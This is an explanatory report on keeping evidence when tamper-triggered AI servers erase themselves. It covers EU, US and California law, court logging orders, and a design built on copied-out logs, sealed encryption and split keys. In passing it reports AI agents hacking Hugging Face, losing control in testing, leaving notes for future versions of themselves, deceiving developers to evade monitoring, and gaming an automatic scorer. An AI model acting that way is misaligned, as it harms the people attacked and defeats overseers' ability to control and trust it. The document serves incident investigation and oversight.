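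Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article doesn't specifically require them to include a model's written reasoning.

Article 19 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Six months would have been too short for Claude's attack of January 2026, which Anthropic took about seven months to discover.

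An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

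The sealed server from the first section probably wouldn't be covered, because approving invoices isn't a listed high-risk use. If the same server screened job applicants, a full wipe could destroy logs that the provider or the customer has to keep. Articles 19 and 26 make no exception for hardware that erases itself, so the safest way to comply would be to keep a second copy of the logs.

### Reporting an incident before altering the system

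The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

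The provider must then investigate, but Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, describes the same rule in the Commission's draft guidance.

Read literally, this doesn't prohibit an automatic wipe triggered by tampering, because the wipe isn't an investigation and happens before anyone has reported anything. It is less clear that a provider may deliberately delete a model after the report. The provider might call the deletion corrective action, which Article 73(6) also requires, but destroying the only copy would affect any later evaluation.

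A wipe could also leave the provider unable to tell whether it must report the incident. That duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the transcripts may be the only evidence of that link.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, under the timetable in *Article 113*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so as of December 2026 Article 73 has little or no practical effect.

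The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can already order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance, and can fine a company that disobeys. The power to order retention covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. An order can't recover data that a device has already wiped. A company that received one would have to copy the remaining data or turn off any trigger that could destroy it.

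| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keeping logs for six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |
| Incident reports; no altering before informing authorities (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally applies, with little practical effect |
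| Keeping data when ordered (Article 75a) | Mainly companies that make both model and system | Applies |
| Recording and reporting incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 |

### The most capable models and the Commission's inquiries

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A self-erasing server would help protect the model, but if it holds the only logs, erasing them could make it impossible to document and report the incident.

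The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out, within five days. They also agree to analyse the causes, including the inputs and outputs involved as far as possible, and to keep incident documentation for at least five years. That requirement covers what a company gathers about an incident it knows of, so it doesn't protect logs that are deleted before anyone notices the incident.

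Whether these duties cover the attack on Hugging Face is disputed. They apply once a model is on the market, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI says the main cause was a research model it never released. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the duties may still cover part of the incident.

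The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Providers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers to such requests, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. This power matters because AI providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outside investigators, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out.

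In early December, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the tests because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

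### What American courts expect

In the United States, the main duty to preserve evidence comes from the courts. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal judge in New York held that such a company must also suspend routine deletion, which is called a litigation hold.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when electronic evidence is lost. It applies when a party had a duty to preserve data, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost data that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it or deciding the case against that party, only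 after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

In a letter dated 3 August, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned of sanctions if it didn't (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The categories include earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, concerns about testing safeguards, and notes that an agent apparently left for future versions of itself. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter as formal legal notice, though it isn't a court order.

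One category in the letter is all materials relating "in any way" to the pre-release model. That wording is broad enough to include the weights, though the letter doesn't mention them. If OpenAI had deleted the research model after receiving the letter, it would have had to defend the deletion in any later lawsuit. It had already chosen to lock the weights rather than delete them.

The reimaging of compromised machines that began on 19 July is harder to assess. It had a legitimate security purpose, and OpenAI didn't find the Hugging Face credentials until the next day. A court would want to know what the responders could foresee and whether they copied the disks first.

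Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California, which had not signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The records of more than 50 other incidents may therefore be evidence too. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

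The case is in a state court, so California's rules on lost evidence apply instead of Rule 37(e). Those rules generally protect a party that loses electronic data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a dispute over erased school surveillance video, an appeal court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely rather than a remote possibility.

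### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Unlike Article 55, SB 53 therefore clearly covers some incidents with unreleased models.

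The definition also covers theft of weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues. If thieves stole a model from a sealed server and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable. Deception can qualify before any harm occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. The evidence for that is disputable, because most of the deception that Wijk and colleagues found was aimed at an automatic scorer.

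New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. It shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law is mainly about keeping evidence. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not generally require developers to keep transcripts, logs or weights. A company could file its report on time and then delete the transcripts, unless a lawsuit was foreseeable or another law required it to keep them.

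### Laws and contracts that favour deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase data about them. The company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or has to keep it under EU or national law, but the possibility that an incident might come to light one day is a weak reason to keep every conversation indefinitely. The GDPR also allows data to be restricted, which closely resembles quarantine because the company stores the data but mostly may not use it.

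However, the GDPR doesn't always favour erasure. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental destruction, and European regulators' guidance gives the loss of a decryption key as an example of data becoming unavailable. If a false trigger erased the only key to a hospital's patient records, the hospital might have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, even though no outsider saw the records.

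Contracts can prevent evidence from existing. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the model's provider keeps none of the customer's inputs or outputs, so neither a thief nor an investigator can get them from the provider. Unless the customer keeps its own transcripts, nobody can review what the model did.

Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this when companies built models from data they wrongly obtained or used. In 2021, it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without parental consent. These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from such models after deleting the data used to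 train them.

An FTC order to delete a model could destroy evidence if the same model had also caused an accident. But these orders commonly let a company keep material that another law or a court requires it to keep, including evidence for pending litigation. The company can restrict access to the model until the case ends and delete it afterwards.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the duty to keep data conflicted with the duty to delete it. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The newspaper argued that some of these conversations could show ChatGPT reproducing Times articles, and that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

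On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered free and paid personal accounts and many business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-data-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy promises to people not involved in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI stored the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

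In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement negotiated by the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations after 26 September, about four and a half months after the original order. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and to continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers identified. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

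The order overrode a routine deletion schedule and users' requests to delete their data, so a court could probably also require an operator to stop a sealed server from erasing its transcripts. The dispute also showed how much privacy people can lose under such an order when a company has no narrower way to preserve evidence. If the sealed server used a separate key for each customer or run, a court could protect the relevant transcripts without keeping everyone else's.

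### Is an automatic wipe unlawful destruction of evidence?

No court is known to have ruled on whether a tamper response installed in advance for security can be unlawful destruction of evidence. The analysis below is therefore inferred, mainly from US federal law and cases about other kinds of deletion.

Installing a tamper-triggered erasure device is probably lawful in itself, since the US government's standard requires tamper response at its higher levels. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court noted that companies commonly have document policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid policy is not wrongful under ordinary circumstances. If cold weather causes a sealed server to wipe itself when nobody expects a lawsuit, its owner has probably not broken any duty to preserve evidence for court.

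Adopting a deletion policy before a lawsuit doesn't protect a company that is already planning for litigation. In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the chip designer Rambus had unlawfully destroyed documents under a retention policy, because Rambus could already foresee suing over its patents. A developer that installed self-erasing servers after customers began complaining about its agent would face a similar argument.

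Timing is more difficult when a burglary triggers the wipe. The break-in may make a lawsuit foreseeable, but the evidence is gone milliseconds later, before anyone could start a litigation hold. The committee that drafted the current Rule 37(e) noted in 2015 that floods and malicious software can destroy evidence without any fault by its owner, but that courts may need to consider how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them. A company that buys a self-erasing server knows about the risk, so a judge could reasonably ask why it kept the only copy of the transcripts there.

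The company's position is much weaker if it has already received a preservation letter. Google left a 24-hour automatic deletion setting in place for many employee chats while it was being sued over its app store. In 2023, a federal judge found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the jury in Epic Games's case was told it could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. Google's deletions were certain to happen, but a tamper response may never be triggered. At the false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year assumed earlier, a server under a two-year hold has only about a 1 in 500 chance of wiping itself by accident. Rule 37(e) requires only reasonable steps, so that risk might be acceptable if the data were very difficult to copy, but it is hard to defend for transcripts, which are small and easy to copy.

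Working memory is different because saving it is expensive and investigators can usually recompute most of it. Courts can still order a company to preserve it, though. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to start preserving user data that existed only briefly in its servers' memory, but did not punish the site for failing to save it earlier. A company that loses a key-value cache in a wipe would have a good defence unless a court had specifically ordered it to save the cache.

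The purpose of the trigger would also be important evidence of intent. A sensor that erases keys when someone drills into the case has an obvious security purpose, but an alarm that erases transcripts when the model misbehaves is much harder to justify, since a lock would normally stop the model and the transcripts don't make it more dangerous. If emails showed that managers chose the wipe to keep regulators from learning about misbehaviour, they could face criminal charges. Knowingly destroying records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, carries up to 20 years in prison under federal law. The same law could apply to someone who opened the case to set off an otherwise legitimate sensor.

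A surviving copy is the best protection against sanctions. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply if other evidence can replace what was lost, so a company that had already copied its transcripts elsewhere could let the server erase the originals. The backup of the weights would help in the same way, but only if the company could prove that it matched the erased version. Without a copy, a company that received a preservation letter would need a way to export the transcripts without opening the server's case, because opening it would destroy them.

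## Can a system lock out an attacker and still keep the evidence?

A surviving copy protects a company in court, and it also removes most of the conflict between erasure and investigation. If the transcripts are already on another machine when the tamper alarm goes off, the sealed server can destroy its keys and investigators will still have the records they would ask for first. Such a design combines four established techniques. The server copies its logs to another machine as it writes them, links the entries with hashes, and encrypts the evidence so that only investigators can read it, and several people share the decryption key.

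The design can't save all the evidence, because when a thief breaks into the case, the server has to erase its keys before it has time to copy its working memory.

### Copying the log out

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones, at least until a set date. If the server sends each entry there immediately, a wipe of the server destroys only the entries that haven't arrived. A server that handles 5,000 tokens per second produces about 20 KB of text per second, so a one-second delay puts about 20 KB at risk. Because the customer's data can't leave the building, the storage would be on a recorder in another room.

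An intruder could also try to send the weights out along the line to the recorder. If the hardware limits that line to 20 KB per second, copying 1 TB of weights would take about 19 months.

A hash chain reveals later changes to the log, as the section on flight recorders explained, but it doesn't protect the end of the log. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. For the same reason, an intruder could delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. An intruder who controls the whole log could also write a new chain from the beginning.

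To detect this, someone else has to hold a recent hash. The sealed server could send the developer its latest hash and entry count every second, which adds up to about 1 GB a year. If each entry includes a random number, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the text, so the customer's data stays private.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others still have to trust an operator who runs its own append-only log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Parties who agree in advance on a neutral outsider can use a timestamping service or a public log. A blockchain is most useful when they haven't agreed on one. The developer and the customer already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it.

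### A second account of the run

A log can be false even if nobody has altered it since it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent's harness a hash chain over its own log, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

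Careful reading misses many altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, an AI reader based on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better analysis of a log can't make up for records missing from it. Suppose an agent sends three emails with permission and one without, and leaves the unauthorized one out of its log. The log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the three permitted emails, so no method that uses only this log can confirm that every email had permission. A mail gateway that records each message independently would show the unauthorized email.

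The same approach worked well in the *Hearsay* experiments. A separate program recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and the researchers' software compared them with the harness's log. On runs with a model from a third company, using rules fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had omitted some of the model's tool calls from the log in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted.

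The sealed server could therefore send the recorder two logs of the agent's activity, one from the agent's software and one from a separate component that every message and tool call must pass through. Someone who falsified the first log would also have to falsify the second to avoid a mismatch.

### Sealing evidence to investigators

The recorder contains confidential data, so a thief may try to steal it instead of the server. Public-key encryption lets the server write evidence that it can't read afterwards. Investigators create a pair of keys. The server needs only the public key to encrypt data, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

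Public-key encryption is slow for large files, so in practice the server generates a random one-time key and encrypts the evidence with that. It then encrypts the one-time key with the investigators' public key and destroys the unencrypted copy. From then on, the server, its owner and any intruder are all unable to decrypt the evidence.

Confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a program even from the machine's operator, already uses this method in the other direction. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an isolated program that sends a fresh public key when it requests the key to a model's weights. The key service encrypts the weights' key with that public key, so nobody else on the machine can read it.

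A server can keep sealing evidence after it has erased all its secrets, because the public key it seals with isn't secret. But an intruder can use the same key to seal false evidence. The server should therefore sign each package before erasing its signing key, and investigators should treat unsigned packages with caution.

Working memory is harder to seal than logs. Confidential computing switches off debugging functions such as memory dumps, because an attacker could use them to read the weights. Petrie and Aarne add that confidential computing currently blocks other devices from reading accelerator memory directly. The approved software would therefore need its own function for capturing memory, which must never output anything unencrypted. Both the developer and the customer would have to inspect that code, since a flaw could expose the model and the customer's data.

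### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the investigators' private key can read everything the server has sealed. A single holder might lose the key or sell it. Giving copies to several people guards against loss but gives thieves more targets. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

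The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. To let any three of five custodians rebuild a key, a computer chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each custodian one point on it. Three custodians can calculate the parabola and find the key where it crosses the axis. Two can't, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height.

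In practice, the computer works with remainders instead of ordinary numbers. Suppose that the key is 9 and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 13. The computer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and forms

q(x) = 9 + 2x + 5x².

Custodian 1 gets q(1) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 3. The others get q(2) to q(5) in the same way.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
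| Share | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can rebuild the key by adding three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third:

3 × 3 − 3 × 7 + 8 = −4, and −4 + 13 = 9.

Other groups of three use different multipliers. If only custodians 1 and 2 meet, they get 9 − 21 = −12, which equals 1 in this arithmetic. The key is therefore 1 plus the third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 12, so the key could be too, and the two custodians have learned nothing about it. A real key is much larger, so the computer uses a prime much larger than 13. Each share is no longer than the key.

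The number of keyholders required for decryption affects whether the data can be recovered. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 online election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key, so nobody could ever learn the result. The association decided to rerun the election and let any two of the three trustees decrypt the result.

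That change guards against loss but lets two trustees collude. The table below assumes that each trustee has a 5 percent chance of losing their share and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can rebuild the key | Chance that thieves can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, no shares | 5% | 5% |
| Three of three | 14% | 0.01% |
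| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For the sealed server, the five custodians could be the developer, the customer, an insurer, a regulator and an independent investigation body. Even together, the developer and the customer could neither open the evidence nor stop the other three from opening it.

### An alarm, second by second

Suppose software on the sealed server detects an intruder on the network. A security module inside the case controls the response. It holds the key that decrypts the weights, and it has stored a second copy of that key next to the encrypted weights. This copy is encrypted with a public key, and the five custodians share the matching private key. The times below are invented, except for the copying times, which are calculated from the amount of data and the link speed.

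| Time with a 50 GB/s link | Time with a 1 GB/s link | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s | Halt the model, but leave the power on so that memory keeps its contents |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 s | Cut every network connection except a one-way link to the recorder |
| 0.2 s | 0.2 s | Send the last log entries, about 20 KB, and a signed final hash |
| 0.3–1.1 s | 0.3–40.3 s | Encrypt 40 GB of working memory and send it to the recorder |
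| 1.1 s | 40.3 s | Destroy the local keys and clear the accelerators' memory |
| Afterwards | Afterwards | Leave the encrypted weights on the drives |

Copying the working memory takes

40 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.8 seconds, or 40 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 40 seconds,

provided that the module can encrypt the data as fast as the link carries it. A busy server may have several times as much working memory, so the module needs a time limit. With a limit of five seconds and the slower link, it would save 5 GB. It should start with the memory of the programs around the model, since investigators can usually recompute the key-value cache.

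A 50 GB/s link could carry all the weights out in 20 seconds. The module should therefore open the link only after an alarm, send only sealed data over it, and close it after a fixed amount. Everyday logs can use the slow line.

If the mesh in the case breaks at any point, the module immediately destroys the keys, because even a 0.8-second delay could be too long. Investigators would then have the logs up to about the last second, but not the contents of working memory.

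### When the alarm is false, induced or real

Once the staff trace a false alarm to a harmless cause, the developer sends the server its key again. Decrypting 1 TB from drives that read 5 GB per second takes 200 seconds. Nobody has to open the evidence, so the custodians don't need to meet, and the recorder can delete the sealed memory unread. If a cold night set off the sensors in the case, the developer may also have to replace the module, but the transcripts survive.

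An outsider who sets off the alarm by manipulating the model only interrupts the service, but might do it every week to keep the server offline. This is a good reason to let the developer restart the server without the custodians once a hash confirms that the weights are unchanged, and to involve the custodians only when someone wants to read evidence.

The customer can destroy evidence more easily than an outsider can. If its staff have something to hide, they can drill into the server and then smash the recorder in the next room. The hashes held by the developer would prove that the records existed and how many entries they had, but not what the entries contained. The only full remedy is a sealed copy outside the building. Neither the customer nor the developer could read that copy alone, so a contract might allow it even where it forbids ordinary copies. A customer with strict privacy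 duties may still refuse.

A burglar who steals the drives gets only encrypted data, unless they read the key before the sensors reacted. A network intruder loses the connection within a fraction of a second, and the captured memory may show how the intruder got in. If the model itself caused the harm, investigators have the transcript, and three custodians can unlock the exact weights for resampling. They can also unlock weights that an insider altered on the server, which have no backup, but only if the module encrypts every change under a key that the custodians can recover.

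### Four responses compared

Immediate erasure destroys every key on the server as soon as the alarm sounds, without copying anything first. A reversible lock stops the model and cuts the network but keeps the keys inside the module. Delayed erasure locks the module first, then destroys the keys a day later unless someone cancels. Quarantine with split keys is the sequence described above.

| Response | Protection against theft | Evidence kept | Harm from a false trigger | Resistance to an induced wipe |
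|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate erasure | Strongest, even against a thief inside the case | None on the server that anyone can read | High | None |
| Reversible lock | Good against a network intruder, weak against someone who takes the server | Everything on the drives, and memory while the power stays on | Low | High, because nothing is erased |
| Lock, then erasure after a day | Same as the lock for a day, then same as erasure | Everything for a day, then nothing | Low if someone cancels in time, otherwise high | Moderate, because the attacker has to keep anyone from cancelling |
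| Quarantine with split keys | Close to erasure, but three custodians can undo it | Logs, encrypted weights and usually some memory | Low to moderate | High if a copy is out of the attacker's reach |

Quarantine has an advantage over immediate erasure because it separates two decisions that erasure combines. Within milliseconds, the server can give up its own ability to read the weights, and people can decide later whether anyone should ever read them again. This reduces both the cost of restoring service and the value of the lost evidence, so under the cost rule from the section on false triggers, the server can act on weaker alarms.

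This approach isn't the best choice everywhere. In a guarded data center, where the main threat comes over the network, a reversible lock preserves nearly as much evidence and is simpler to run. OpenAI's quarantine of its research model likewise relied on restricted storage and new encryption keys. Custodians add little for a military vehicle that the enemy may capture, if its owner has a backup of the model. Immediate erasure makes sense in that case, with the vehicle sending logs home by radio whenever it has a connection.

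Delayed erasure is the compromise that protects evidence least. People have only a day to preserve everything, and an intruder who can block their messages for that long can still cause the erasure. It is more useful for a server whose transcripts are already copied elsewhere.

### Objections

A store of sealed evidence from many servers would attract thieves and spies. They couldn't read the encrypted evidence without the private key, but they could copy it and wait years for a chance to steal the key. Using a separate key pair for each customer would limit what one stolen key could open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights, and logging every use. The same precautions would suit the investigators' private key, which they should need only a few times a year. The weights can stay out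 of the store, on the server's own drives and under a different key pair, so that someone who opens the logs doesn't also get the model.

Custodians might collude, or someone might force them to cooperate. The percentages in the table above assume independent custodians, and five companies in one country aren't independent if its government can compel them all. Choosing custodians in several countries helps, but it slows down justified requests. Shamir's scheme also allows custodians to replace all their shares without changing the key. If they destroy the old shares, a thief who stole one last year can't combine it with one stolen this year. As a further protection, the election trustees each contributed a partial decryption instead of handing over a share, so the complete key never existed in one place.

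The objection about delay is partly right, because the keys still exist while the server copies its memory. With a network intruder, the delay adds little risk. Even if the attempt to cut the network failed, a one-gigabit connection could carry only 0.1 GB in 0.8 seconds, or 0.01 percent of the weights, and 5 GB in 40 seconds, or 0.5 percent. If an attacker has broken into the server's case, no delay is acceptable, so the server doesn't save its working memory. This is the only situation in which the design still has to choose between security and evidence.

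Logs also contain private data, so keeping them longer increases the privacy risk. In its guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less to work with, and advises companies to decide how to balance privacy and evidence before an incident. Encryption partly solves this problem. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, removes the encrypted content of old entries after a set period but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. People can then have their data erased without breaking the record of what the agent was allowed to do.

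Selective reading has a security weakness in the recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues, which derives the key to each entry from a key for the whole batch. A court that obtained the batch key could read every entry in the batch, and deleting one entry's key doesn't make that entry unreadable while the batch key exists.

### The first hours

Published guidance broadly supports this order of steps. CISA tells ransomware victims to isolate affected systems first and to shut down only those they can't disconnect, because shutting down destroys evidence in memory. Its *Ransomware Response* checklist recommends taking a disk image and a memory capture from a sample of the affected machines, and protecting evidence that disappears quickly or is due to be deleted soon.

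Microsoft puts stopping the harm ahead of investigating it, but wants the investigation to run alongside containment. Its responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and extend the protections. Lasting fixes to the model come later. Because the same prompt may produce a different answer later, they keep monitoring after each stage instead of relying on one successful test.

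*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends isolating systems, revoking leaked keys and switching to a safe earlier version of the model. It also assigns roles in advance. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do it, and lawyers advise.

Switching back to an earlier version of a model can destroy evidence if its files overwrite those of the current version. Before making the switch, a company should set the current version aside and record its hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend signing the weights as well as hashing them, and freezing the document store and configuration. They also want a verifiable, timestamped record that links the observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and documents in use. They describe their workflow as an initial framework that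 nobody has yet tested on a collection of real investigations.

The sealed server finishes its automatic steps within a minute, and people have the rest of the first hour to check them. They should confirm that the recorder has the last log entries and that the final hash matches the one the developer received. They should also suspend routine deletion and replace any passwords or keys the intruder may have seen. With the Tesla case in mind, someone should locate the sealed package and copy it to a second place. By the end of the first day, the developer and the customer need to decide whether to restart the server or ask the custodians to open the evidence.

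### What is in use and what is only proposed

Most of the parts have worked for years outside AI. Hash chains began as a way to timestamp documents, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili recounts. Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs, now covers billions of the certificates that identify websites, according to *Right to History* (2026). The same paper cites a design that can prove facts about a log of 80 million events with 3 KB of data. Split keys protect the root key of DNSSEC, a system for checking internet addresses. Any five of the seven key holders can rebuild the root key after a disaster, according to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing.

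Researchers have tested some of these parts together for AI agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues combined hash chains, outside anchoring and encrypted entries. They tested the anchoring on a public test blockchain, but used only five real agent runs, with 38 events in all. Dai and colleagues tested a second record on hundreds of runs with real agent software. They kept that record in their own sandbox, so their results don't show how well it would withstand an intruder who also attacks the recorder.

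A sealed AI server would detect an attack, seal its working memory, destroy its keys and later let custodians recover the weights. This full sequence is still a proposal, and no published test of it is known. Capturing accelerator memory is the least developed step. The easiest is copying transcripts to a separate recorder, which a company can do today without new hardware.
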